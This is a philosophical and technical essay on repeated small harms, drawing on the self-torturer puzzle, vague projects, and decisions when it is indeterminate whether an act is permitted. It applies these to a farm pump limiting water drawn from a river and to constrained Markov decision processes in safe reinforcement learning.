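According to Arntzenius and McCarthy, the self-torturer's trade gets worse as he goes along. Tenenbaum and Raffman look for a case in which the trade stays the same. Many smokers would enjoy the next cigarette and think that one can't matter, but they don't think any amount of smoking is worth an early death. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer, rather than damaging the lungs bit by bit.

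If each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer (an invented figure), a single cigarette is nearly harmless. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000, and their chance of cancer is 1 − 0.99999²⁹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But the next cigarette always gives the same pleasure for the same risk, no matter how many they have already smoked. If preferences stay constant, orthodox theory seems to allow only two policies, smoking whenever possible and never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational. They also give the examples of a parent who doesn't bother with the child's car seat on a short trip and a driver who speeds slightly to avoid being late.

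An orthodox theorist can accept more of the smoking example than the paper suggests. The total risk grows more slowly than the number of cigarettes, so if one cigarette is worth its risk and the pleasures are additive, 292,000 are worth theirs. A smoker who thinks a lifetime of smoking isn't worth it should conclude that no single cigarette is either. Someone who smokes a few and then quits may enjoy the first few more. Still, the example shows that a worsening trade-off can't explain every repeated harm. If each unit pumped had the same tiny chance of killing the fish, the next unit would never be a worse trade-off than the last.

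### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman keep all of the self-torturer's judgements and change the theory of rationality. They start with the example of writing a book, which takes many hours of work, although no particular minute is necessary. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon would usually do the book no harm, but a writer who reads one more whenever this is true will never finish. They call such a project vague because its success depends on a pattern of activity over time and no single moment decides it.

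On their view, a vague project imposes one requirement over its whole course, which is to do enough to complete the project acceptably. It also gives permissions, such as allowing the writer to work on the book now even though reading would be the better choice if this moment were considered alone. A person can therefore be irrational over a year without having been irrational at any moment in it, which they call "top-down irrationality". They contrast the book with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Anyone who walks past the first six has to stop at the seventh, but no single moment is the last chance to work on the book.

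The self-torturer has two vague projects, living relatively free of pain and making enough money. He may refuse a payment for the sake of the first, but he can't refuse every payment without giving up the second. He is rational if he ends with an acceptable amount of both, and it doesn't matter whether he stops at setting 25 or 26. Barry is offered only one injection, not a series, so he has no such permission and should take the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps at every stage, blames his pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He ends in agony but doesn't seem irrational, because he never had a chance to consider the series.

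White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't say when the permissions apply. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office is leaking radiation. If you stay to work on an article, you will probably shorten your life considerably, and if you leave, you can finish it at home. Writing serves a vague project, but obviously you should leave. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that emergencies cancel a permission, since nobody may type another page while a loved one is in a burning building. But it is hard to find a rule that cancels the permission to keep writing in the office and preserves the self-torturer's permission. A natural candidate is that you should substantially advance one project whenever the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any other. Under that rule you should leave the office, but the self-torturer should also go all the way to setting 1,000, since every payment makes him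 much richer and no single step makes him noticeably worse off.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have vague projects. He suggests that a writer wants to write a better book and to spend less time on it, both of which come in degrees, as he had argued harm does. He mentions one possible exception, a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud.

### The cairn-builder

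In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson defends orthodox theory in another way. He accepts that the projects are vague and argues that the puzzle is a practical sorites, a sorites argument about what to do. Unlike someone who hears the usual argument about heaps, a person with a decision to make can't decline to answer in the middle of the series, because doing nothing is also a choice.

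Elson takes his example from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills, but one stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a few stones. He can always put off starting, so he never builds it. Elson first considers a precise version, in which a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of value. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd loses 4 units each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He has ten hours until nightfall and can't stop once he has started.

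He should watch television for two and a half hours and then move 15 stones, for a net value of 200 − (15 × 4) = 140. If he starts half an hour earlier, he moves 16 stones and gets 136. If he starts half an hour later, he moves 14, has no cairn and loses 56. Another half-hour of television is the better choice at every point except one, and if he maximises value correctly, he starts work at that point.

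If we treat "cairn" as vague again, the claim that one stone never matters is another tolerance principle, and standard theories of vagueness reject such principles. So orthodox theory never implied that the shepherd should wait all day.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated something like this. They say the self-torturer has to decide at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, rather than look for the last bearable pain. Elson answers by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A binary desire is either satisfied or not, like his own wish to see the polar bears in Churchill or the shepherd's wish for a cairn. An essentially comparative desire is for more or less of something, with no level at which it is satisfied, like the wish for more money or less pain. The kind of desire affects what someone should do after going too far. A shepherd who has left it too late to finish the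 cairn should give up and enjoy the television, since part of a cairn is worth nothing to him. A self-torturer who has gone too far should stop at once, because each further step makes things worse.

Comparative desires can produce a sorites too. In Elson's model, the money adds 5 units of value per setting, while the pain at setting n subtracts about 1.33ⁿ units in total. The money grows faster at first, but the pain later overtakes its rate of growth. The net value is about 31.9 at setting 9, 32.5 at 10 and 31.7 at 11, so the man should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact, so the single best setting is replaced by a borderline zone, where it is indeterminate or unknowable whether each setting is the best. Every setting outside the zone is definitely not the best, so the man should pick any setting inside it. His situation is like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical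 example that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay.

Elson concedes that he hasn't explained how a truly imperceptible step could be worth refusing $10,000 to avoid. His model also subtracts the badness of the pain from the value of the money, which assumes that every exact version of the man's preferences is transitive. Quinn's defenders reject that assumption, so the model explains how the puzzle could be a sorites without proving that it must be. The assumption is still a natural one, and it seems right for a farm's trade-off between water and fish.

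### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a sensible setting in advance and stick to it. The man then has a reason to stop that the weekly comparison doesn't give him, which is that he decided to stop there. Michael Bratman adds that if the man abandons a plan to stop at 25, he should expect to slide to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason why a rational person would slide. He could stop at 26, which he prefers to 25, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with that.

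White points out that a plan can't be the whole explanation. The man might never make one, assume he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and end at 1,000. He would have broken no rule about keeping plans, but he would clearly have gone wrong. White proposes that he act as if he had made a sensible plan, taking a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. At setting 400, he is responsible for having gone all the way from 0 to 400, and the last step is only a small part of that.

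A promise to buy milk works the same way. If the shop on your way home closes early, you have an excuse for coming home without any. If it closed while you were having a beer with friends, you should walk to the shop that stays open late, even though the walk is equally inconvenient in both cases. It usually makes sense to ignore past losses, but here what you did earlier affects what you should do now.

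White borrows a method from Erik Carlson to decide which plans are reasonable. The man compares settings far enough apart to give clear answers, such as every fiftieth. If he clearly prefers 300 to every lower setting on the list, and clearly prefers some lower setting to 350, he should plan to stop at 300.

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, thinks that an actual resolution matters more than this. His character Quintin has resolved to stop at 50 but would prefer 51. He can get there only by knocking the dial by accident, which he can't choose to do, or by giving in to the temptation that the resolution was meant to resist. Portmore argues that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. White's rule would let Quintin go on to 51. Portmore doesn't require a resolution before the first step, only when going on without one would risk overshooting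 every good stopping point, and he allows Quintin to reconsider if something relevant changes. He defends the ban on reconsidering mainly as intuitive, which will not persuade anyone who thinks Quintin is turning down a better outcome.

All these proposals face the objection that the stopping point is arbitrary. If 300 is sensible, so is 301. Carlson's list doesn't help much, because comparing every seventieth setting might have given 280. He recommends the smallest spacing that still gives clear answers, but how small that is seems vague too. Duncan MacIntosh accepts the arbitrariness and would let the man draw a number at random from a roughly bounded safe region, while Portmore takes no position on whether a better method exists. The objection does show that nobody could fault the man for having planned on 301 instead. It doesn't show that he can do without a number, or that he should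 reopen the question when he gets there. (J. Robert G. Williams has argued that arbitrary choices can bind later ones in indeterminate cases more generally.)

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that an agent who repeats a small harm doesn't need to fix a stopping point in advance. People who browse the web during a break usually stop in time to finish their work, even though they haven't chosen the exact second at which they will stop. Presumably some brute psychological mechanism stops them. A pump has no such mechanism unless an engineer builds one, and the engineer will have to give that mechanism a number at which to stop the pump or a rule for producing that number.

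### What the pump should do

Suppose again that the *n*th unit of water does damage worth about *n*/350 and brings in a gain of 1, but that the farmer can't say exactly where the damage starts to exceed the gain. That point might be anywhere from 300 to 400 units. The views then imply different instructions for the controller.

| View | Instruction to the controller |
|---|---|
| Arntzenius and McCarthy | Estimate the expected damage from the next unit and stop when it exceeds 1 |
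| Tenenbaum and Raffman | Stop at any total that leaves both the farm and the fish acceptably well off |
| Elson | Stop anywhere in the borderline zone, from about 300 to 400 |
| Quinn and Bratman | Fix a total such as 330 before the season and keep to it |
| White | Pump a unit only if a sensible plan made before the season could have included it |
| Portmore | Fix a total before there is a risk of overshooting, and don't raise it merely because another unit is worth 1 |

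None of these instructions would let the pump run to 600, and they all rule out pumping "whenever one more unit makes no noticeable difference". The controller needs the running total to follow any of them on a river whose fish decline smoothly. A controller that has information only about the next unit is in the same position as the amnesiac self-torturer.

They disagree about whether 331 units could be a mistake when 330 were not, but the answer makes very little difference here. Stopping at 350 gives a net value of about 174.5, and stopping anywhere from 300 to 400 loses less than 4 of that. An arbitrary limit therefore loses little value when harm grows smoothly. But if the fish population collapses at 412, a limit of 420 is far worse than a limit of 400, and the engineer has a good reason to choose from the lower end of the range.

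Elson's distinction matters most if the pump has already taken too much. If a controller's only aim is the binary one of keeping the season's total acceptable, further pumping makes no difference to that aim once the total is clearly unacceptable, so the controller would keep pumping for whatever gain remains. A controller that counts each further loss of fish as worse would shut the pump off.

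## Choosing when it is indeterminate whether an act is permitted

Elson's advice to stop anywhere in the borderline zone suits a farmer who is only weighing his own profit against his own wish for a living river. It works less well if the fish matter morally, or if people downstream depend on them, and the farmer wants to know whether he is permitted to pump the 350th unit. If that question has no settled answer, the rule "do only what is permitted" doesn't tell him whether to stop.

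*Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) begins with a choice between rescuing a friend and rescuing some strangers. You may choose the friend over a few strangers, but not over very many. No exact number seems to mark the change, and Dougherty suggests thirteen as a borderline case. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how many cents you must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be at a restaurant by seven. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester 2025) takes an example from Miriam Schoenfield in which the time adds up second by second. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31.

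A few philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, doubt that moral questions are ever indeterminate. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) replies that they would have to explain away every moral sorites series, such as the one about how much blood one can take from a person without acting wrongly.

Dougherty also distinguishes moral vagueness from the difficulty of comparing unlike values. Some philosophers hold that Mozart was neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor exactly as creative. There may likewise be no exact point in an embryo's development at which it becomes wrong to destroy it, but this vagueness doesn't seem to come from comparing two values. Incomparability is itself vague. In a row of imaginary Michelangelos, each slightly less creative than the last, none seems to be the first who is clearly less creative than Mozart.

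### Where the vagueness of "permitted" comes from

The moral limit may be exact but unknown to us, as epistemicists think the limits of vague words are in general. Dougherty points out that someone who believes in objective morality can accept such a limit without supposing that our loose usage fixes it. If nature separates orangutans from other apes at an exact point, the word "orangutan" may refer to exactly that group, even though our usage matches it only roughly. Likewise, if moral kinds are part of the world, "permitted" could have an exact boundary that depends little on how we use the word.

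If there is a sharp cutoff between permitted and forbidden acts, its location is a moral fact that nobody can know. Suppose your promise obliges you to pay up to $35.41 for the taxi and not a cent more. You couldn't discover that figure by reflection, so you could never act on it, and many philosophers think a moral fact must be able to guide somebody. The distinction between right and wrong would also look less important if a single cent could decide it.

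Williams describes another problem with Timothy Williamson's version of the hidden limit. Williamson explains our ignorance of the limit by supposing that slightly different usage would have moved it. But what moral words refer to doesn't seem to change with usage. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine two planets with almost the same language, except that people on one apply "permissible" along consequentialist lines and people on the other follow Kant. Visitors would think that the two societies disagree about what is permissible, rather than that they mean different things by the word. If such a large difference in usage doesn't change what the word refers to, a small one presumably doesn't either. Someone who believes in exact moral kinds can accept this, but then has to attribute our ignorance to our limited powers of investigation. On either version, more inquiry might narrow the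 range of possible limits, but it would never identify the last permitted unit.

A less mysterious possibility is that people have never settled exactly what "permitted" covers. Rohan Sud has defended an account of this kind. The way people use the word makes it clear that 100 units are permitted and 600 are not, but it is compatible with many exact meanings that set the limit somewhere in between. This account must be right about some limits. If a law forbids "serious damage" to a fishery, and what is permitted depends on the law, then the vagueness of "serious damage" makes "permitted" vague too.

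Dougherty doubts that gaps in linguistic convention fully explain why it can be indeterminate whether an act is permitted. Someone who can't decide whether to call a reddish-orange patch red can stop worrying on learning that the conventions of English don't cover it, because there is nothing more to know about the patch. But someone who has to decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week fetus still has to decide after learning the same thing about "permissible". Likewise, a farmer who learns that English has no rule for the 350th unit still has to pump it or leave it in the river. If a gap in convention is the explanation, no inquiry could find the limit, although a legislature could create one.

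The two-planet story is a problem here too, because if usage doesn't determine where "permitted" stops applying, gaps in usage can't explain why the boundary is blurred. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who believes in objective moral facts should locate the vagueness in those facts. In Elizabeth Barnes and Williams's general theory of such indeterminacy, the 350th unit is permitted in one possible state of affairs and not in another, and it is unsettled which obtains. Someone who knew everything about the river still couldn't find the limit. The usual objection, which David Lewis pressed, is that vagueness in the world itself makes no sense. Dougherty sets the idea aside, though he doesn't think it hopeless.

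MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, explains vagueness in terms of people's plans for using words. His example is a new worker in an apple-sorting plant, who can see exactly how wide every apple is but has to learn from a supervisor which ones to call "large". When the supervisor calls an 84-millimetre apple large, she is proposing that they both apply the word to apples at least that wide, since the worker already knows the apple's size. An apple is borderline if nobody has made a plan about whether to call it large. MacFarlane argues that a hidden cut-off, at 87 or 88 millimetres, couldn't explain how people communicate, since neither speaker nor listener would know what it was.

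This works well for apples, because people can move the boundary of "large" to suit the job. It is harder to accept for "permitted", because a farm can't make 500 units permissible by planning to call that amount "permitted".

Gamester keeps the idea that moral judgements express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, but adds a test whose result no individual controls. In the test, reasonable people keep improving their moral outlooks by their own standards, for instance by learning more facts and removing inconsistencies. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further improvement. The 350th unit is determinately permitted if "permitted" is the only stable verdict that any of them could reach, and determinately wrong if "wrong" is. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the unit is permitted, because they would either never settle on a verdict or settle on opposite ones.

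By this definition, inquiry can't locate an indeterminate limit. But nobody could have good grounds for calling the limit indeterminate without a lot of inquiry first, which should ease Scheffler's worry about giving up too early. The main difficulty is that reasonable people may disagree forever about many things, such as eating meat, and these would all count as indeterminate. Gamester answers that we can be stricter about who counts as reasonable, but then the definition depends heavily on what "reasonable" means.

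For a farmer who has to act, the important difference between accounts of vagueness is whether they leave him ordinarily uncertain. A hidden limit does, and he can weigh the chances of crossing it. Even this is disputed, because Williams thinks that uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values need different treatment. Suppose an act is worth 1 if it falls under some vague moral term and 0 if it doesn't, you are half confident that it does, and a safe alternative is worth 0.8. If your doubt is about a fact, the act has an expected value of 0.5 and you should take the alternative. If your doubt is about morality, Williams would leave it out of the calculation, so the act is worth either 1 or 0 and you can't know whether the alternative is better.

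### Choosing arbitrarily and keeping to the choice

If there is no fact to be uncertain about, the farmer needs another kind of rule. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops one with the help of sharpenings. In his main example, which he adapts from Peter van Inwagen, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change him radically. A man called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha is entirely selfish. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha hands over the money he was going to spend on a last party. Williams assigns these values:

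| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, he could average the outcomes, which would make investing worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. Williams doesn't think indeterminacy justifies averaging. Investing is best on one sharpening and rejecting on the other. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening. Williams adds a stricter rule, Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, with the chance of each act equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

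These rules can lead to a pointless loss when applied to one choice at a time. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice would allow it. Alpha would then end with +5 or −95, which is 5 worse on both sharpenings than the +10 or −90 he would have had if he had rejected the original offer.

Williams therefore makes earlier choices bind later ones. Each act rules out the sharpenings on which it wasn't best, and every later act must be best on at least one that remains. Once Alpha has invested, only the sharpening on which he is Omega remains, so he must refuse the refund. Alpha may treat the remaining sharpenings only as a record that keeps his actions consistent. Williams is more attracted to the idea that Alpha has made up his mind and now believes he will survive, even though he had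 no grounds for choosing that belief over its opposite.

Adam Elga found an awkward case for this rule. Suppose Alpha can earn 1 extra by putting off the decision for five minutes, but knows he will then choose at random. Waiting is worth 56 on the first sharpening, where investing now is better, and −94 on the second, where rejecting now is better. The rule therefore forbids him to wait, although waiting would gain him 1 whichever option he then chose. Williams's preferred solution is to build into each sharpening the assumption that Alpha will later choose rationally by that sharpening's standards. Waiting is then worth 101 on the first and −89 on the second, and is the best option on both.

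The repair works, but it requires Alpha to be certain, on each sharpening, of a choice he knows is a matter of chance. Oddly, it also allows Alpha to choose at random but not to toss a coin and act on the result, because tossing a coin is still worth only 56 or −94. Williams accepts this, since a person who tosses a coin hasn't made up their mind about anything. If a pump set its limit with a random-number generator, it is hard to say whether it would be choosing at random or doing the equivalent of tossing a coin.

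### Forced choices along a series

Williams tests the rule on the forced march, in which a speaker has to give a verdict on every case in a sorites series. He imagines 99 colour patches that are borderline cases of "red". The boundary could fall in any of 100 places, and each place is one sharpening. The first patch is red on 99 of the 100 sharpenings, so the speaker almost certainly calls it red, which rules out the one sharpening on which it isn't. The second patch is red on 98 of the remaining 99. A speaker who has called the first 90 patches red still has a 9 in 10 chance of calling the 91st red, compared with 9 in 100 for a speaker who sees only that patch.

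This fits the pressure people feel to repeat their last answer. It also fits their reluctance to accept that the boundary lies between any particular pair of neighbours, because that is true on only one sharpening in a hundred. But Williams notes that people who change their answer may then want to take back their last few verdicts, and his rule doesn't allow for that.

The pump can face a similar series of choices. Let *c* be the first total that is too much, with one sharpening for each whole number from 101 to 600, and suppose the farm should take as much water as the limit allows. At 100 units, pumping one more is best on 499 of the 500 sharpenings, so a pump that follows Randomize continues with probability 499/500. At 590 units it still has a 9 in 10 chance of continuing, although only one season in 50 gets that far. Its final total is equally likely to be any whole number from 100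 to 599. Half of all seasons end at 350 units or more, and a fifth at 500 or more, which is a poor result if the aim is to protect the fish.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams defends a moral version of the rule, under which an agent may do anything that isn't determinately wrong. He argues that nobody could criticise such an act from a neutral position. To blame the farmer for the 350th unit, a critic would have to take a side on whether adding it was wrong, which is indeterminate.

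The rule faces an obvious difficulty when a clearly permitted option is also available. Suppose you have promised a bowerbird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The rule allows both, but surely you should bring the spoon. Williams agrees that a moral person would, because bringing the fork would be an unreliable way of doing the right thing. By the same reasoning, the farmer may pump up to 599 units, but a good farmer who could avoid doing wrong by stopping at 100 would stop there. The farmer's restraint then depends mostly on character, though one might have expected it to come from the rule.

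### Indeterminacy-dominance

Other rules deal directly with which options are choiceworthy, meaning that they make sense to choose. Under the conservative rule, which seems implicit in Susanna Rinard's work on imprecise beliefs, determinately permitted options are choiceworthy, determinately impermissible ones are not, and there is no fact about whether the rest are. Under the liberal rule, only determinately permitted options are choiceworthy, unless there are none, in which case every indeterminately permitted option is. Philosophers sometimes credit the liberal rule to Williams, but his moral rule is more lenient, since it allows the greenish-blue fork.

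A case with three options makes trouble for both. Alice is about to enter the same machine as Alpha, and it is indeterminate whether the woman who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that woman to receive $20,000 (Wealth) or $1 (Pittance), or to watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000 (Generous). Alice wants money for herself. If she is there to watch, family duty makes her value Bob's money as much as her own, but otherwise she would rather he stayed poor. She doesn't care about anybody else's money. Her rankings are:

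| Option | The woman is Alice | The woman is not Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | best | worst |
| Wealth | second | joint best |
| Pittance | worst | joint best |

If "permitted" means "at least as good as every alternative", each option is permitted on exactly one sharpening. Pittance is therefore choiceworthy under the liberal rule, and under the conservative rule there is no fact about whether it is. But choosing Pittance would be absurd, because Wealth is better if the woman is Alice and just as good if she isn't.

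Pittance is indeterminacy-dominated. An option has this defect if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. Three further rules exclude such options:

- **Modest:** determinately permitted options are choiceworthy, determinately impermissible ones are not, and an indeterminately permitted option is choiceworthy if nothing indeterminacy-dominates it.
- **Ordinal hedging:** an option is choiceworthy if nothing indeterminacy-dominates it, even if it is best on no sharpening.
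- **Cardinal hedging:** give each option a numerical value on every sharpening, add up the values, and choose an option with the highest sum.

Modest and ordinal hedging differ over compromises, such as an option that comes second on every sharpening while each of its rivals comes first on one sharpening and last on another. Ordinal hedging allows this option, but Modest rules it out because it is determinately not the best.

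Ordinal hedging sometimes allows too much. Bertha, who is also selfish, will enter the machine in a week. She can have $100 now, or $1,000 for the woman who comes out, or $50.01 for each of them. If that woman is Bertha, splitting the money gives her 2 cents more than taking the $100. If the woman is somebody else, splitting costs Bertha $49.99. No option indeterminacy-dominates the split, so ordinal hedging permits it, but it is a silly choice. Cardinal hedging avoids it by counting the size of the gains and losses. Adding Bertha's payoffs across the two possibilities gives $200 for the first option, $1,000 for the second and $150.03 for the split, so she should arrange the $1,000.

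### The rules applied to the pump

How much each rule lets the farm pump depends heavily on what "permitted" means. Suppose it means only that the season's total stays below the limit. Totals up to 100 are below the limit on every sharpening, so they are determinately permitted. A total of 600 is determinately impermissible, and everything in between is indeterminate. The liberal and modest rules both require the farm to pump no more than 100. So does ordinal hedging, if staying below the limit is all that counts, because 100 then dominates every higher total. Under the conservative rule, totals up to 100 are also choiceworthy, but there is no fact about whether 350 is.

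Now suppose that "permitted" means doing the best one can within the limit, perhaps because people need the wheat. The best total on each sharpening is *c* − 1, so every total from 100 to 599 is best on exactly one sharpening, and none is determinately permitted. The liberal, modest and ordinal hedging rules now allow any total in that range. This small change in the meaning of "permitted" raises the highest choiceworthy total from 100 to 599, although the river and the sharpenings are the same.

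Cardinal hedging needs numbers. Let a total of *T* units be worth *T* if it is below the limit. If it isn't, suppose that the water brings in nothing and the farm also bears a penalty *L* for the breach. For any *T* from 100 to 600, the limit is above *T* on 600 − *T* sharpenings, and *T* breaches it on the other *T* − 100. The sum to maximise is

*T*(600 − *T*) − *L*(*T* − 100).

Adding one unit to a total of *T* changes this sum by 599 − 2*T* − *L*, so the best total is 300 − *L*/2 or 100, whichever is larger.

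| Penalty *L* | Best total | Sharpenings on which it breaches the limit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 40% | 180 |
| 100 | 250 | 30% | 145 |
| 200 | 200 | 20% | 120 |
| 400 or more | 100 | 0% | 100 |

This pattern is attractive because the farm becomes more cautious as a breach becomes worse, and ends up in the clear zone when a breach is bad enough. But it depends on the assumption that a farm in breach gets nothing for its water. If the farm keeps the value of the water and only pays the penalty, the sum is 500*T* − *L*(*T* − 100), and each extra unit changes it by 500 − *L*. With a penalty of 400, the best total is 600, which breaches the limit on every sharpening, whereas the same penalty led to a total of 100 under the first assumption. Anyone who builds this rule into a controller has to decide first how much value a breach takes away, which is also a moral question.

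### Weights, edges and compromise

The sum gives all 500 sharpenings the same weight. This is neutral only with respect to units of water, though it can be defended on the ground that no sharpening has a better claim than the others. If, as before, the *n*th unit does damage worth *n*/350, later units kill more fish than earlier ones. Giving equal weight to equal amounts of damage would then put more weight on the higher limits, and with no penalty the best total would rise from 300 to 346. The idea of a sharpening doesn't determine whether to count water or fish. The rule allows unequal weights, but they would need a justification, and it is hard to see what evidence could support them if there is no fact about where the limit is.

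The list of sharpenings also runs from exactly 101 to exactly 600, although the borderline zone has no sharp edges. If "permitted" means staying below the limit, moving the end of the clear zone from 100 to 140 would raise the safe total to 140 under the liberal and modest rules. Cardinal hedging with a penalty of 100 would still give 250, but its answer would rise to 270 if the sharpenings ran up to 640. Each of these rules therefore needs an exact boundary somewhere, and the vagueness of "permitted" doesn't provide one.

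A deeper complaint is that cardinal hedging treats indeterminacy as if it were uncertainty. The sum divided by 500 equals the expected value for a farmer who thinks there is a hidden limit, equally likely to be any number from 101 to 600. But an uncertain farmer can look for evidence and hope to be right. It makes little sense to hope that the 350th unit is permitted if you know there is no fact about whether it is.

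Ruth Chang's work on hard choices supports the complaint. Suppose you are torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity, because there is no fact about how much art is worth one night of shelter. In practice, adding a penny to one gift would leave you just as torn, whereas it would decide the choice if the two gifts were merely tied in expected value.

Williams thinks indeterminacy leaves no room for compromise. He imagines a patient who is a borderline case of being alive. A doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the doctor were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpening that counts the patient as alive, and no treatment is best on the other. Williams forbids the cheap treatment because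 it is best on neither. Many people will find this too strict. A doctor who chose the cheap treatment would at least avoid the worst outcome on both sharpenings, and it is not obvious why the absence of a fact about whether the patient is alive should make that unreasonable.

In the river case, the two approaches can agree at first. If the penalty for a breach is 100, cardinal hedging gives a total of 250. That total is also the best one on the sharpening that puts the limit at 251, so Williams would allow the farmer to choose it. The approaches disagree the following year if the penalty doubles. Cardinal hedging would lower the total to 200, but a farmer who follows Williams has already ruled out every limit except 251 and would have to keep pumping 250.

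## Formal models of a learned limit on accumulated cost

Whichever rule the farmer follows, the controller needs the limit in a form it can compute with. Engineers usually use a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. This is the standard model in safe reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some cost low. A CMDP consists of:

- states *s*, which describe the situation, such as the date and the river's level
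- actions *a*, such as pumping a unit of water in the next hour or leaving it in the river
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state
- a reward *r* at each step, here 1 for each unit pumped
- a cost *c* at each step, here also 1 for each unit pumped
- a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, which shrinks rewards and costs the later they come
- a cost budget *d*, the greatest accumulated cost that the constraint allows.

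The agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy earns the most expected reward while satisfying

E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …] ≤ *d*,

where *c*₀ is the cost of the first step, *c*₁ the cost of the next, and so on. E is the average over many runs of the same policy.

Most training methods turn the constraint into a penalty by maximising the expected reward minus λ × (expected cost − *d*), where λ is the multiplier. If the average cost in a batch of runs is above the budget *d*, the method raises λ. If it is below, the method lowers λ, though never below zero. Suppose the budget is 350 units and there is no discount. With λ at 0.5, each unit taken adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the penalty, so the pump learns to take all it can. The cost then exceeds the budget, λ rises past 1, and the pump learns to take less. With small enough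 adjustments to λ, the cost may settle near 350, but it can swing above and below the budget on the way.

### An average within budget and seasons far over it

A pump that takes 350 units every season satisfies this constraint, and so does one that takes either 100 or 600 units with equal probability, because its average is also 350. The two earn the same reward, so they are equally good under the model, even though the second ruins the river in about half of all seasons.

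Part of the problem is that every unit has the same cost. If the *n*th unit costs *n*/350, as in the river whose fish decline smoothly, a season of 350 units costs 175.5, while the coin-tossing pump costs 264.8 on average. A budget of 175.5 rules out the coin-tossing pump. But whoever sets the costs has to know how the damage grows, and the controller has to track how much it has already pumped.

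In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured the gap between averages and single runs. They trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. Some versions had the ordinary constraint on average cost, while others had a constraint on the average excess, E[max(cost − 25, 0)] ≤ 0, so that a run under budget couldn't make up for one over it. Most versions also received their running total of cost.

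| Constraint | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no running total | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| Average cost, with running total | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| Excess cost, trained for one budget | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Excess cost, trained for many budgets | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 33.3 |

The car with the ordinary constraint stayed well within budget on average, but it went over in almost three runs out of ten and used nearly twice the budget in those runs. Limiting the excess made breaches rarer and smaller but reduced the reward. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the harms of separate runs add up. If every run harms the same river, and the river never recovers, the budget should cover all the runs together. If each run is a season on a different river, restraint on one does not protect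 the fish in another.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a common multiplier method, which completed only 47 and 45 per cent of episodes safely on two navigation tasks. An older method, constrained policy optimisation, reached 86 and 82 per cent but earned negative rewards on both tasks.

### Discounting a total that never shrinks

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 per step for ever adds up to

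1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A pump that took one unit every hour forever would therefore never exceed a budget of 350, or even 101, regardless of its effect on the river. The 460th unit would add only about 0.01 to the discounted total.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, under standard conditions, a discounted constraint is equivalent to a limit on average cost per step. Such a limit makes sense for a river that recovers at a steady rate, but it doesn't bound a total that only grows. The discount also gives the most weight to the earliest damage. The healing of old damage wouldn't justify this weighting, because healing would make the most recent damage matter most.

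Benchmarks often combine a discount with an undiscounted budget. The car's budget of 25, for example, applies to the plain sum of its costs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that a discounted running total performed much worse than a plain one. To match the discount, the running total has to grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step. With γ at 0.99, an early cost of 1 would count as about 100 after 460 steps.

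### The running total as part of the state

A policy in a CMDP usually depends only on the current state. If the state contains the date and the river's level but not the meter reading, the policy cannot follow the rule "stop at 350", because a pump that has taken 100 units must behave the same as one that has taken 349 on the same day at the same river level.

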